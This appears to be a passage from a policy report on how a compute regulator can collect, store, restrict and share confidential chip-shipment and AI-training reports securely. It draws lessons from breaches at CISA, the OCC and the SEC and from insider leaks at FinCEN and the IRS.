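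Files can contain information their authors did not mean to share. The Bureau of Industry and Security encourages companies that comment on its rules to print and scan the public version of their comments, because readers can sometimes recover text blacked out electronically. Similarly, a spreadsheet of shipments could contain a hidden column of customer names. The regulator can prevent this with a fixed form that accepts only the required fields, which also gives attackers fewer ways to send malicious software.

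The officer's software signs the report with the company's private key, encrypts the signed report with a new random key, and encrypts that random key with the regulator's public key. Only a machine holding the regulator's private key can decrypt the report, and that machine should be inside the regulator's network, away from the website. The regulator then uses the company's public key to check who signed the report and whether anyone has changed it since.

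Most websites encrypt only the connection, so the server can read a file as soon as it arrives. If the officer encrypts the file with the regulator's public key before uploading it, an intruder on the server finds only scrambled data. An intruder who controlled the website could still replace that key with their own and read whatever companies sent next. To prevent this, the officer's software should check the key against a copy that the regulator supplied at registration.

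CISA used the AES cipher with 256-bit keys. There are about 1.2 × 10^77 possible keys, too many for anyone to try them all. The public-key step is more vulnerable, because a large quantum computer could break the methods in common use. An intelligence service could record encrypted reports now and decrypt them when it has such a machine. In 2024 NIST published standards for methods designed to resist quantum attacks, and regulators should use them for customer names and other records that stay sensitive for a decade.

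**Confirming receipt.** The receiving server returns a signed receipt with the time and a fingerprint of the encrypted file. The server maker can keep this as proof for its licence exemption. The receipt shows only that a file arrived, so the regulator should send a second receipt once it has decrypted the report and checked the signature.

Every few minutes, an internal machine collects new files from the website, which then deletes its copies. The link can pass through a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction, so malicious software that arrives with a report can't send data back through it. Receipts then need a separate, tightly restricted path. If 500 companies file every month, they will submit 30,000 files over five years. With prompt deletion, an intruder on the website would find only the few that had just arrived, all encrypted.

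**Separating names from technical data.** The archive replaces the server maker's name with a random code and stores the list matching codes to names in another database, under different administrators. The code should not be calculated from the name, because an attacker could run every chip supplier's name through the same calculation in under a second and see which results matched. Even a random code gives large companies limited protection. If the technical table shows 20,000 chips arriving in Brazil in November, a reader who follows the industry can probably guess whose they were.

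The archive encrypts each report with a separate key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The master key is held in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it, so a thief who copied the entire database couldn't read the reports. When an official opens a report, the module decrypts only that report's key and logs the request on a system that the archive's administrators can't edit.

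A thief using an official's account could still use the module to open reports, so the regulator should limit how many each account can open. At 50 a day, opening one year's 6,000 reports would take 120 days. But the OCC's attackers had access for about 640 days, enough to open 32,000 reports at that rate. Because the limit only slows a thief down, someone also has to check the log.

CISA advises organisations to keep encrypted backups offline, where ransomware cannot reach them, and to practise restoring them. The master key needs a backup too, because losing it would make the archive unreadable. The regulator can divide a copy among five officials so that any three can rebuild it. In simplified form, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each official holds one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, but two reveal nothing about the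 key because parabolas through those two points can cross the axis at any height.

Backups complicate deletion, since an old copy may still contain a report that the regulator is legally required to delete. If each report is encrypted with its own key, destroying that key makes every copy of the report unreadable, provided that the regulator also destroys backups of the key.

Regulators should test these protections by having an outside team try to steal a planted report every few months. This would provide better evidence than a formal approval, which can become outdated when someone discovers a new flaw. That happened in January 2024 with CISA's chemical-security tool, which the agency had assessed and authorised before use under NIST's Risk Management Framework, the standard federal procedure for approving a system.

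### Choosing a channel

The server maker's report went through a web portal, which suits most routine filings. The Bureau of Industry and Security already takes export licence applications this way, though it may allow paper forms in some cases, such as when an applicant has filed no more than once in the previous 12 months. No single channel suits every report, so the channels below are assigned according to how much harm a leak of each kind of data would do.

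| Channel | Protects against | Cost | Reports that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Little, since readable copies accumulate in mailboxes | Almost nothing | None; use it only to arrange calls and visits |
| Web portal with encrypted files | Interception, fake senders and theft from the web server | Moderate to build, with constant maintenance | Monthly shipments, yes-or-no answers about thresholds |
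| Dedicated government network | Attackers who search the internet for weak systems | High, with special equipment at every company | Frequent reports on training schedules from a few large developers |
| Physical delivery of an encrypted drive | Remote attacks in transit | Low per delivery, but slow | Customer lists requested in an investigation |
| Reading room at the company | Theft from the regulator, which holds no copy | High in travel and staff time | Protections around model weights and sites |

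A dedicated network for the server maker would be hard to justify. The government would have to install terminals that never connect to the internet and secure the rooms that hold them, including at offices abroad. An infected terminal might also reach the others on the network, so each end would still need its own defences even without an internet connection.

Couriers cost less but take longer. At $200 a delivery, 500 companies filing every month would spend $1.2 million a year, and few overseas offices could meet a next-business-day deadline. The regulator would also have to open each drive on an isolated machine in case it carried malware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026) asks arms exporters for annual reports both on paper and electronically. Sending both gives the regulator a spare copy but does not make the information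 safer, because a thief needs only one.

In a reading room, an official views the records on the company's screen and takes away a conclusion, such as "meets the standard". This is slow, and an official comparing ten sites must remember what they saw at each or take notes, which then need protection too. A cryptographic commitment filed beforehand would expose any change the company made to the records between visits.

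### One archive or many

If a supplier reports sending 4,096 chips to Brazil and the data centre reports receiving 3,500, a regulator that stores both filings centrally can automatically flag the difference overnight. If the companies kept the records themselves, an official would have to suspect a discrepancy before asking for both figures.

Distributing the records does not necessarily reduce the amount an attacker can expect to steal. Suppose a central archive has a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year, and an intruder would take everything. The expected loss is 5 per cent of the records. If ten companies each hold a tenth of the records and face the same risk, the expected loss is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one break-in is much higher:

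1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent

Storing compute reports across ten companies, instead of all with the regulator, makes losses more frequent but smaller. This is usually better, because a thief who steals one company's reports cannot combine them with the other nine sets to learn what no single set reveals. But if the companies are easier to break into than the regulator, with a 10 per cent risk each, the expected loss doubles and the chance of at least one break-in rises to 65 per cent.

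The calculation also assumes that break-ins happen independently, which is often untrue. In January 2024, attackers used vulnerabilities in one brand of remote-access device to compromise both the chemical-security tool and CISA Gateway, another of the agency's systems. Ten companies that all used that device could lose their records in the same week. Regulators should therefore ask which products each record holder depends on, as well as whether the holder meets a security standard.

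Some records are already spread across companies, since exporters keep their own records of data centres' customer checks. Exporters range from large chip makers to small resellers, and a small reseller may keep ownership records in an ordinary shared folder. If a regulator relies on companies to hold sensitive records, it should at least require them to encrypt the files, store the keys separately and report any theft.

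The regulator should probably keep the shipment figures and threshold answers it does collect in one central store. To investigate the missing 596 chips, an official could bring the two filings and the companies' names together in a temporary workspace that erases itself when the case closes.

### The first 72 hours

Department of Homeland Security policy requires a breach response team to meet within 72 hours of the first notification of a major privacy incident. In the chemical-security case, the team met on 28 March 2024, 62 days after the vendor's warning but only three days after the department decided the incident was "major". The OCC took 55 days to reach the same decision about its own breach. When the deadline depends on an official label, an agency can respond weeks late without breaking the rule, so a compute regulator's 72 hours should start at the first credible sign of an intruder.

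A breach's classification can also depend on the wrong data. The department classified the chemical-security breach as major because it involved personal information, although the plants' security plans might interest a saboteur more. Compute reports contain few personal details, so possible access to company secrets should be enough to trigger the deadline for reporting a breach.

To contain a breach, technicians disconnect the affected system from the network in the first few hours, as CISA did. They also preserve a copy of its memory and logs, because rebooting or wiping it too soon could destroy the evidence of what the intruder took. They disable the compromised accounts and set the hardware security module to reject all requests. The OCC went further and reset every credential in its Microsoft system. The response team should talk by phone or on separate accounts, because an intruder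 in the email system could read its plans. Somebody also has to tell the head of the agency that day. Piwowar (2017), then an SEC commissioner, said in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he had only recently learned of the previous year's break-in at the SEC.

**Establishing what the intruder took.** During the first day, investigators should list the records that the intruder definitely opened, those they could have reached and those that the logs rule out. They can start with the module's log, which shows each report that anyone unlocked. They must also check whether any records were changed. If someone has altered a shipment figure, the company's signature on the original report will no longer match. This work may take weeks, as the OCC found when it had to read through the stolen emails, but a provisional list is enough to start warning people.

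By the end of the second day, the regulator should contact every company whose records the intruder could have reached, even if it has no proof of theft. CISA wrote to chemical plants on 20 June 2024, 146 days after it learned of the intrusion (CISA, 2024). Until a plant is warned, it won't know to move a camera or change an access code that the intruder may have read about. The regulator should telephone named contacts, because criminals could use stolen reports to send convincing fake warnings.

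CISA had never collected contact details for the people it vetted, so it had to ask the plants to voluntarily tell them about the breach. Data minimisation usually makes a breach less harmful, but here it left the agency unable to contact the people affected. A compute regulator should keep an emergency contact for each company and require suppliers that file information about their customers to be able to contact those customers.

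Early reassurances are risky. The SEC first said it believed the intruders had not seen personal information, then found the names, birth dates and social security numbers of two people in a test filing, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review*. Law360's *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach* criticised the agency for releasing its statement after working hours and burying the news in a long text about other cybersecurity matters. The OCC's first notice reported a "limited number" of affected accounts and no sign of harm to the financial sector. About six weeks later, the OCC admitted that hackers had read sensitive information about banks. A regulator would do better to state in its first warning which records the intruder could have reached and when it will next report.

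After a breach, the regulator should immediately stop accepting uploads and say so publicly. Bloomberg Law reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information electronically with the OCC after its breach. A bank can send its examiner papers by hand, but a chip supplier has to file every month to keep its exemption, so the regulator needs the power, agreed in advance, to extend deadlines during an outage.

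In the meantime, the server maker could deliver a single sheet of paper containing a cryptographic commitment to its report. This would later prove that the company had finished the report on time and not changed it since. The commitment must include a long random number that the company keeps secret. Without one, a thief who knew everything in the report except the number of chips could try every quantity up to 100,000 and see which produced the code on the sheet.

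The portal should reopen only after outside specialists have tested it and the other routes into the archive. Although the known break-in at the OCC was through email, the agency asked the security firm Mandiant to review its secure website and file-transfer system. It also asked a second firm, CrowdStrike, for a similar assessment.

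## Controlling staff access and checking the regulator

Security testers look for ways an outsider could get into a portal, but an official with a valid account already has access, and the hardware security module will decrypt any report that account is allowed to open. Court filings and audits describe how two US agencies each lost thousands of confidential records through people they trusted.

### Two leaks from the inside

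Banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser there, passed these reports to a journalist from October 2017 until her arrest a year later. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison* that she had access to every report she leaked. She saved the reports, with thousands of other sensitive files, to a flash drive FinCEN had given her, then texted pictures of the reports over an encrypted app. Nicodemus, who edits *Compliance Week*, puts the number of reports at 2,100.

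FinCEN supplied the device, so it plainly had no working limit on exports. It is less certain that she read files she had no reason to see. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel, a law firm, the criminal complaint suggests that she had no official task relating to the files, which concerned Russia, Iran and terrorist groups. But The Washington Times (2018) quotes a passage stating only that she had no known project with the same names as her folders, one of which was called "Debacle". This is weaker evidence, because folder names need not match project names.

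The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had warned of the risk in 2009. GAO's *Information Security* found that FinCEN and the agencies whose computers it relied on did not always restrict people to the data their jobs required, or log what they did in databases.

The Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the department independently from within, later examined a period that includes the leak. Its *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2024) reports that nearly 14,000 people could directly search the database of reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). Of 104 active accounts in the auditors' sample, 49 had no confirmation of a background check. FinCEN closed the accounts of six out of 43 departed employees late, and one account stayed open for 24 days.

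Edwards was a current employee with a valid account, so none of this explains the leak. FinCEN's activity logs are more relevant. They mixed users' actions with automatic ones, so FinCEN could not say when it had disabled particular accounts. If its records of searches were equally hard to read, FinCEN would have struggled to tell who had opened a leaked report.

Charles Littlejohn's theft from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took more skill. The Justice Department's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) says he rejoined a consulting firm in 2017 hoping to leak a high-ranking official's tax returns, and gained access to unmasked taxpayer data in February 2018. The appeal judgment, *United States v. Charles Littlejohn* (Walker, 2026), names the official as President Trump.

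Littlejohn ran broad searches that would include the president's records, because searching for the president by name might have attracted attention. IRS controls could detect and block large uploads and downloads, but he found a gap in them and sent the data to a private website. In 2020 he used the same method to take the records of about 7,600 of the wealthiest Americans and 600 entities. Some of the records were more than 15 years old.

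Most of the usual controls failed in Littlejohn's case. The IRS had trained him repeatedly on the criminal penalties for leaking, but he leaked anyway. His account let him collect thousands of people's returns in one search, and nobody stopped him. Investigators identified him more than three years after his last known leak of the president's returns. By then he had deleted nearly all the files in his profile on his work laptop and destroyed the virtual machines (simulated computers) he had used to move the data.

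The IRS was also slow to work out whom to warn. A spokesman spoke of more than 70,000 notices in May 2024, but the agency had mailed 405,427 by February 2025, according to the House Judiciary Committee (2025). The IRS said it received details of all the affected taxpayers only after Littlejohn's sentencing, in deference to the criminal case. A compute regulator should keep its own list of the records each account has opened, so that it can warn companies without waiting for a trial.

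The IRS says it has since limited internal sharing, improved its logs and disabled external storage, as FedScoop reports. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, had not yet verified these claims when Federal News Network covered them in 2024. That September, TIGTA's *Compliance Data Warehouse Security Needs Improvement* (2024) examined a large research database. It warns that the agency was not reviewing logged events promptly, so unauthorised access could be going unnoticed, according to a passage quoted by Americans for Tax Reform (2024), a campaign group. This may not be the database Littlejohn used, which the sentencing memorandum does not name.

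### Who may see what

Need-to-know access means letting a person see a record only when an assigned task requires it. Seniority makes no difference, so a department head with no decision to make sees nothing. The sample form for a data centre with 20,000 chips would pass through the hands of people in five roles:

- The intake clerk registers companies' officers, answers their calls and chases late reports.
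- The technical analyst compares chip counts, power use and threshold answers across all sites.
- The investigator examines a particular company when something looks wrong.
- The senior official decides on licences and penalties.
- The system administrator keeps the computers running and has no reason to read any report.

| Field | Intake clerk | Technical analyst | Investigator | Senior official | System administrator |
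|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name and contacts | Yes | No, sees a random code | Assigned cases | Cases awaiting a decision | No |
| Site address | No | No | Assigned cases | Cases awaiting a decision | No |
| Chip counts and power use | No | Yes | Assigned cases | Cases awaiting a decision | No |
| "Yes" or "no" on customer and training thresholds | No | Yes | Assigned cases | Cases awaiting a decision | No |
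| Names of customers behind a "yes" | No | No | Assigned cases, with a second person's approval | Cases awaiting a decision | No |
| Result and date of the security audit | No | No | Assigned cases | Cases awaiting a decision | No |
| Time of arrival and signature check | Yes | No | Assigned cases | No | Yes |

In the table, the clerk sees names but no figures, and the analyst sees figures labelled with random codes. Neither has much information to sell, although the analyst could still recognise the biggest sites from their figures. The investigator poses the greatest risk, because only investigators and senior officials see names and figures together, and investigators open far more files.

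A second person should approve any request for customer names, any export of records and any change to someone's permissions. Without a check on permission changes, an administrator who cannot read reports could create an account that can. The approver should not be the requester's boss or subordinate. Requests for approval also have to be fairly rare, since someone who receives 60 a day will soon approve them all without reading them.

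Staff should lose access to data when the task that required it ends. FinCEN disables an account after 90 days without a login and deletes it after a year. This removes forgotten accounts, but a person who logs in every month keeps access indefinitely, even if they no longer need it. Reynolds's *IRS Data Security Risks Persisted in 2024, Agency Watchdog Finds* reports a worse problem at the IRS, where almost 300 people could still access taxpayer data in mid-2023 after leaving the agency. A compute regulator could tie each permission to a case number and have it expire when the case closes or after 30 days, whichever comes first. An investigator who needed longer would have to explain what work remained.

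Littlejohn's method would work against any system that only flags searches for famous names. An investigator with no case to justify opening a company's file could search for every site in Malaysia with more than 10,000 chips and pick out the company from the results. The regulator can block this by returning only a total, such as 31 sites, when a search covers companies outside the investigator's cases. Totals can still reveal a company if two searches differ by a single site, so the system should refuse to return very small totals and should flag pairs of nearly identical searches.

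For every search, the log should record the account, case number, search terms, number of records returned and anything the user exported. Littlejohn destroyed evidence on machines he controlled, so this log should be stored on the same protected system as the security module's log.

The two leakers got data out by different routes, a flash drive and a private website. Because a list of forbidden routes will always miss some, it is safer to block everything except a short list of approved destinations. The IRS may still not control this well enough. Fox Business' *IRS left sensitive taxpayer info vulnerable to leaks, Inspector General finds* quotes TIGTA as saying that some sensitive systems lacked adequate controls to detect or stop users removing data, though IRS managers dispute some of the report's conclusions.

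Controls on exporting data can't stop someone from photographing a screen with a phone. The regulator can display the user's name and the time faintly across every page, so that a leaked photograph identifies whoever took it. It could also require investigators to leave their phones outside the room when they view customer names.

Edwards presented herself as a whistleblower who had tried official channels first, according to ICIJ's *FinCEN official accused of leaking secret bank records requests time served*. Littlejohn wanted to influence voters and tax policy. Other officials leak for money. In 2013, prosecutors charged an FBI agent, Robert Lustyik, over an alleged scheme to sell suspicious activity reports and other confidential information, according to the National Law Review. Compute reports would be easier to profit from, because an official could use them to trade shares without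 needing a buyer for the information.

US criminal law bars federal employees from working on a matter that would affect a company whose shares they own or a company they are negotiating a job with. But an analyst can misuse a shipment figure without working on any such matter. Everyone who sees shipment or chip data, including analysts who see only codes, should not own individual shares in chip makers, server makers, cloud providers or AI developers, though they could still own broad index funds.

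A regulator's best technical staff are also the people AI companies most want to hire. The regulator should cut off an employee's access to company records on the day they begin discussing a job with a company, and auditors should check what the employee opened in the previous three months. The waiting period before the employee starts the new job could depend on what they saw. Three months might be enough for an analyst who saw shipment figures, because most companies will have published their results by then. An investigator who has read a rival's customer list might have to wait a year. Longer bans would protect more secrets, but they would discourage good engineers from joining the regulator.

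### When an official cannot wait

Investigators will object that all this slows them down. Suppose customs officers in Malaysia are holding a container of 4,000 chips on a Friday night. They must release it at midnight unless the US regulator can say whether the buyer's customers include a listed company, but the only person who can approve a request for customer names is on a plane.

Emergency access lets an investigator open a file at once by typing a reason, without a second approval. The permission covers one company, expires after four hours and does not allow exports. The system immediately alerts the head of the investigator's division and an independent reviewer, who decides within two working days whether there was a real emergency. If there wasn't, the regulator treats the search as a violation.

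Staff may misuse the emergency route because it is quicker. If one search in 50 goes through it, the arrangement is probably working, but if one in five does, either the ordinary rules are too slow or staff are dodging them, and the reviewer should find out which. Most of a compute regulator's work isn't urgent. A licence application takes days or weeks to decide, so waiting an hour for approval makes little difference.

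### How long to keep reports

If 40 companies report monthly, the regulator receives 480 reports a year and 2,400 over five years. If it deletes each report after 12 months, it never holds more than 480, so a thief who copied the archive on a single day after five years would get a fifth as many reports. In the IRS case, Littlejohn was able to take returns dating back more than 15 years in only a few weeks in the summer of 2020 because the IRS still had them.

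Deletion helps less against an intruder who keeps access for a long time. Someone with access for 21 months, about as long as the attackers at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had, would copy 480 reports on the first day and another 840 as they arrived, for a total of 1,320. Without the 12-month retention limit, they would get 3,240.

The right period depends on why the regulator needs the record. The periods below are illustrative.

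| Purpose | Record | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a shipment qualified for its exemption | Monthly shipment report | 12 months |
| Noticing missing chips | Chip counts and power use | 12 months, then one figure a year for five years |
| Checking whether customers or training runs passed a threshold | "Yes" and "no" answers | 12 months |
| Investigating a company | Reports relevant to the case | Until the case and any appeals end |
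| Judging the regulator's own conduct | Decisions and access logs | Ten years |

A 12-month limit makes it harder for investigators to detect evasion that only shows up over years. Suppose a data centre starts with 20,000 chips, reports its count twice a year, and sells 500 chips to smugglers every six months, blaming breakdowns for the losses. After four years, it has sold 4,000 chips, a fifth of the total. But an official who can see only the last two reports finds a drop of 500, which breakdowns could easily explain. This is why the row for missing chips keeps one count a year. Five annual figures would show the decline while giving a thief far less information than the full reports.

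Companies can keep the originals. US export rules already require them to keep most records for five years, and an official who noticed the decline could ask for the old reports. A dishonest operator might rewrite them first, so the regulator can delete a report but keep the cryptographic commitment to it, which would expose any change. An operator that claims to have lost the original should face the same penalty as one that filed a false report.

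This arrangement works only if something makes the official suspicious. The official would probably miss a pattern that does not appear in the annual figures, such as a customer who rents just under the threshold from a different provider each year. A regulator that cares most about catching such patterns will want a longer retention limit for threshold answers, and should accept that a thief could then steal more.

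### Checking the regulator

Managers have little incentive to discover that their own staff are leaking, so auditors outside their chain of command have to check for leaks. They can start with the access log, using software to match every record that staff opened to a case that was active at the time. The auditors can then focus on whether the cases were genuine. Each month they could pick some searches at random and ask the investigators why they ran them. An investigator who invents cases to get at files would pass the software check but might not have a good explanation for the search.

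Penetration tests usually start from outside the system. To test for insiders, the regulator should give the testers an ordinary investigator's account and ask them to steal planted records as Littlejohn did, by running a broad search and uploading the results to a private website. Littlejohn's theft went unnoticed for years, so the test should measure how long detection takes.

**Inspectors general** have the independence and legal powers to find things an agency has overlooked. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that FinCEN had given 11 agencies full copies of its data. About 35,000 people could use these copies, two and a half times the number who could search FinCEN's own database. FinCEN had kept no record of why it started sharing copies or how it had judged each agency's request, and it had never checked that the agencies still needed them. It now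 says it will reassess each agency every five years.

But inspectors general are slow. The figure of 35,000 dates from 2019, but the audit did not appear until February 2026. By then, more than seven years after Edwards's arrest, the inspector general had still not published its report on how FinCEN monitors what people do with the data. A compute regulator would need narrower checks every few months as well as these large reviews.

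**Published counts.** Once a year, the regulator could publish how many people had access, how many records they opened, how often they used emergency access and how many violations it found. It should also publish how many searches the auditors checked, because zero violations means nothing if nobody looked. FinCEN's agreements, for example, required other agencies to tell it when they cut off a user for improper searches, but FinCEN had no documents showing that any agency had reported this, and its staff told auditors the rule was hard to enforce. Annual counts would avoid warning a company that it was under investigation, which monthly counts for a small group of companies might do.

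**Penalties.** Edwards received six months in prison and Littlejohn five years, the most the law allowed for the single charge against him. Littlejohn already knew the risk, so a longer maximum sentence might not have stopped him, but a good chance of being caught within a week might have. Penalties could also apply to the regulator. For example, if it failed two audits in a row, then until it passed one, companies could refuse to send it customer names and instead show them to officials in a reading room. Its managers would then have a reason to fix problems before the auditors arrived.

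The Bureau of Industry and Security is part of the Commerce Department. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (March 2026) from the department's Office of Inspector General says that, despite some progress, the department's cybersecurity programme "still cannot be considered effective overall".

In December 2024, Commerce OIG (2024) reported that the department had still not fully implemented a programme of continuous security monitoring, a weakness that matters particularly for insider threats. It describes the programme as a critical part of the department's plan to move to a "zero trust" design by the end of September 2024. In that design, systems check each request instead of trusting anyone already on the network.

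These findings cover the whole department, which also includes the Census Bureau and the weather service, so the Bureau of Industry and Security may be better or worse than the average. Commerce OIG began its yearly evaluation of the department's information security in April 2026. It can also examine a single bureau, and in January 2026 it published an evaluation of how the International Trade Administration detects and responds to cyber incidents. It could do the same for the Bureau of Industry and Security before the bureau holds a full year of chip-shipment reports.

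## Sharing with other agencies, allies and the public

Access limits and logs protect a compute report only while the regulator holds it, so they would not cover copies like those FinCEN gave to other agencies. A compute regulator will get similar requests from other parts of its own government, from allies, and from journalists and researchers. It can handle each one in six steps:

1. Check that the law allows this recipient to have this data.
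2. Get the purpose in writing and compare it with the purpose for which the regulator collected the data.
3. Try to answer the recipient's question without releasing the record.
4. If the recipient needs the record, remove every field that the purpose does not require.
5. Bind the recipient in writing to limits on use, access and onward sharing, and to a deletion date.
6. Log what was sent and, after the deletion date, verify that the recipient has deleted it.

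The third step prevents the most harm, because recipients cannot leak records they never received. The second step works only if the stated purpose is narrow enough to rule out some uses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 30.60* reserves US export filings for "official purposes", such as statistics and export control. Almost anything a government does is official, so a compute rule should list the agencies that may receive data and give a specific purpose for each.

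### An intelligence agency, a competition authority and an ally

Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security holds the customer list of an American cloud company with 40 customers in Malaysia. An intelligence agency asks for the list because it suspects that some of these customers are Chinese front companies. The export clause in the U.S. Code requires agencies that enforce export controls to exchange the licensing information they need for enforcement. If the intelligence agency has no enforcement role, an official has to decide case by case whether to share the list.

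The agency could submit the 30 names it suspects, and the bureau could return only the matches. If two names match, the agency learns about two customers instead of 40. If the agency objects that its list of suspects is more secret than the customer list, one of its officers could run the search at the bureau, which would record how many names the officer tried but not what they were. The bureau should cap the number of names, because an officer who tried every company registered in Singapore would learn the name of every Singaporean customer.

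The agency will probably then want the ownership papers for the two matches. The bureau can send those and leave out how much capacity each customer rents. It is harder to verify that the agency has deleted the papers, since intelligence agencies rarely let outsiders search their systems, but the agency's inspector general could check. If nobody independent can check, the bureau should show the agency the papers without sending copies.

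A competition authority's request is more likely to fail at the second step. Suppose the authority suspects that the largest cloud companies are buying up chips to keep rivals out. The bureau collected its data to control exports, so a statute with real purpose limitation would require the bureau to refuse. The authority would then have to use its own powers to question the companies. Current US law, however, would let the bureau share the data.

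Even then, the authority may not need the file. Suppose five companies hold 900,000, 700,000, 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 chips. Competition officials often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 4,514 here. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If chips are a fair measure of market share, the bureau can just tell the authority that the market is highly concentrated, and the authority can decide whether to open a case.

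The third request comes from Japan's export-control office, which is deciding whether to license 3,000 chips for a trading company in Thailand. It wants to know whether the United States has refused the same buyer. The sharing provisions in the export clause mention only American bodies, but the clause also protects information exchanged under international agreements, so the bureau would want such an agreement before replying. It could then say that it refused a licence in March because the buyer would not identify its owners. Japan does not need the application, which would also show the American seller's prices and delivery dates. The Japanese office could keep the reply until its own decision and any appeal were final, then delete it and certify the deletion.

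### Permission to pass data on

Suppose Australia now asks Japan about the same buyer. Under originator control, a recipient needs permission from whoever supplied the data before passing it on, so Japan has to ask the American bureau. The bureau can agree, refuse or send Australia a shorter answer. It also learns that Australia is interested in the buyer, and knows whom to warn if the information turns out to be wrong.

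Intelligence agencies have long used originator control for classified documents. The export clause places a similar limit on Congress's auditors, who may pass confidential company information only to Congress. The clause places no such limit on agencies that receive data case by case, so the bureau would have to write originator control into each sharing agreement.

The agreement also has to cover facts copied out of the original document. If a Japanese analyst writes in a memo that the Thai buyer hid its owners, the restriction should apply to that sentence. But if Japan learns the same fact independently, for example from a company register, it should be free to use it. Japan can prove where it learned the fact only if it keeps American material separate from its own.

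Originator control causes delays, which matter when customs officers can hold a container for only a few hours. The bureau could give standing permission for urgent cases if the recipient reports each use the next day. The agency that supplied the information can also abuse the rule to hide its own mistakes. If Japan discovered that the bureau had licensed an obvious front company, the bureau could forbid Japan to tell anyone. The agreement should let each side show the material to its own courts and inspectors without the other's permission.

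### When the recipient's law conflicts with the promise

A Japanese official can promise secrecy in good faith and still have to obey a court or parliamentary committee that orders disclosure. Before sending anything, the bureau should check which local laws could force the recipient to disclose it. The agreement can require the recipient to give notice of any demand and resist it as far as local law allows. If that leaves too much risk, the bureau can instead give a one-word answer or let an official read the file at its embassy.

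Companies face such conflicts too. Under the November 2026 rule, the National Law Review notes, it is a red flag if a foreign data centre does not supply enough information about who owns its customers. A German data centre that withholds shareholders' names because it believes privacy law forbids sending them abroad therefore raises the same red flag as one that has something to hide. It may have to choose between breaking German law and losing the chips.

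Heim and colleagues expect problems of this kind even between close allies. The European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Those judgments are therefore more relevant to shareholders' names than to chip counts. Heim and colleagues also warn that governments would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through compute oversight. They cite a Chinese law that requires companies to assist intelligence work, and American surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

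One proposal is for cloud providers to report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some information with the United States. Suppose a French developer rents chips from an American provider and trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The provider would notify a French regulator, which would check who owned the developer and whether it had done the required safety tests. France might tell the United States only that one French customer had exceeded the threshold and met the requirements. If the developer had failed the tests, France could send the developer's name and the reason it failed.

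This would keep most personal data under French law, and French officials can read French company records and visit the developer's office more easily than American officials can. Heim and colleagues add that the arrangement could encourage allies to adopt similar rules. Without common rules, customers may move to countries that require less information from them.

The arrangement has several gaps. A French subsidiary may have a Chinese parent, and the US government would care more about the parent than the subsidiary's location. The French government might also be lenient with its own leading developer. A provider with customers in 30 countries could end up reporting to 30 regulators, some of them less secure than the American one. The provider would also still hold the original records, and Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to help American investigators obtain data that US providers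 store abroad. France would therefore have to trust the US government not to bypass the arrangement.

An agreement between the two governments could deal with some of this. It could treat a customer as based wherever its ultimate parent company is based, require reports to go to Washington when the parent is in a country outside the arrangement, and let each side audit a sample of the other's checks. The United States could also promise to ask France first, except in emergencies. Rival states could not rely on such promises and would need inspections.

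Allies will increasingly have their own compute reports to compare. Malaysia's trade minister said the country would require data centres to disclose GPU imports, according to The Vanguard USA. If it does, the American and Malaysian governments could check shipments without exchanging files. For example, if an American supplier reported sending 4,096 chips to a site in November, the bureau could ask Malaysia whether the site had declared at least 4,000, and request the exact figure only if it had not.

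### How a published total exposes a company

Suppose the regulator publishes the total number of chips held by the five cloud companies, 1.7 million, without naming anyone. The second-largest company subtracts its own 700,000 and learns that the largest has at most 1 million. The true figure is 900,000, so this upper limit is only 11 per cent too high.

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades because it comes up constantly in business surveys. Counting the companies behind a total does not solve it. The usual minimum is three, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a European handbook, and British law sets a stricter threshold of five for some business statistics. A total covering five companies meets both. A test for dominance by one company might also miss the problem, because the largest company holds 53 per cent of the chips and some versions of the test allow 75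 per cent.

The p% rule takes account of what the second company knows. It treats a total as unsafe if:

total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest

For the five companies, the left side is 100,000 chips. If p is 15, the right side is 135,000, so the regulator should not publish the total. If p were 10, the right side would be 90,000 and the total would pass. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) gives 5 to 25 per cent as the typical range and advises keeping the chosen value secret. If the second company knew that p was 15, a withheld total would suggest to it that the three small companies together held less than 15 per cent as many chips as the largest.

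A company can agree to let the regulator publish a total that exposes it. If the largest company agreed, the regulator would then apply the test to the second-largest. The remaining 100,000 chips are still less than 15 per cent of 700,000 (105,000), so both companies would have to agree.

The regulator has four main ways to protect the total:

| Method | What the regulator publishes | What the second company learns about the largest | Main weakness |
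|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nothing for these five companies | Nothing new | Readers may recover the total from other tables |
| Wider bands | "1 to 2 million" | It has at most 1.3 million chips | Too coarse to show a year's growth |
| Delay | 1.7 million, two years later | It had at most 1 million two years ago | Little help for facts that rarely change |
| Added noise | 1.7 million plus or minus a random error | Depends on the size of the error | Either too accurate or useless |

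Withholding one number is rarely enough. If the regulator publishes a national total of 2.5 million chips and a figure of 800,000 for universities and government laboratories, anyone can subtract to find the withheld number, 1.7 million. The regulator therefore has to withhold a second figure. That figure should cover more than one organisation, because a single organisation could subtract its own chips and recover the first.

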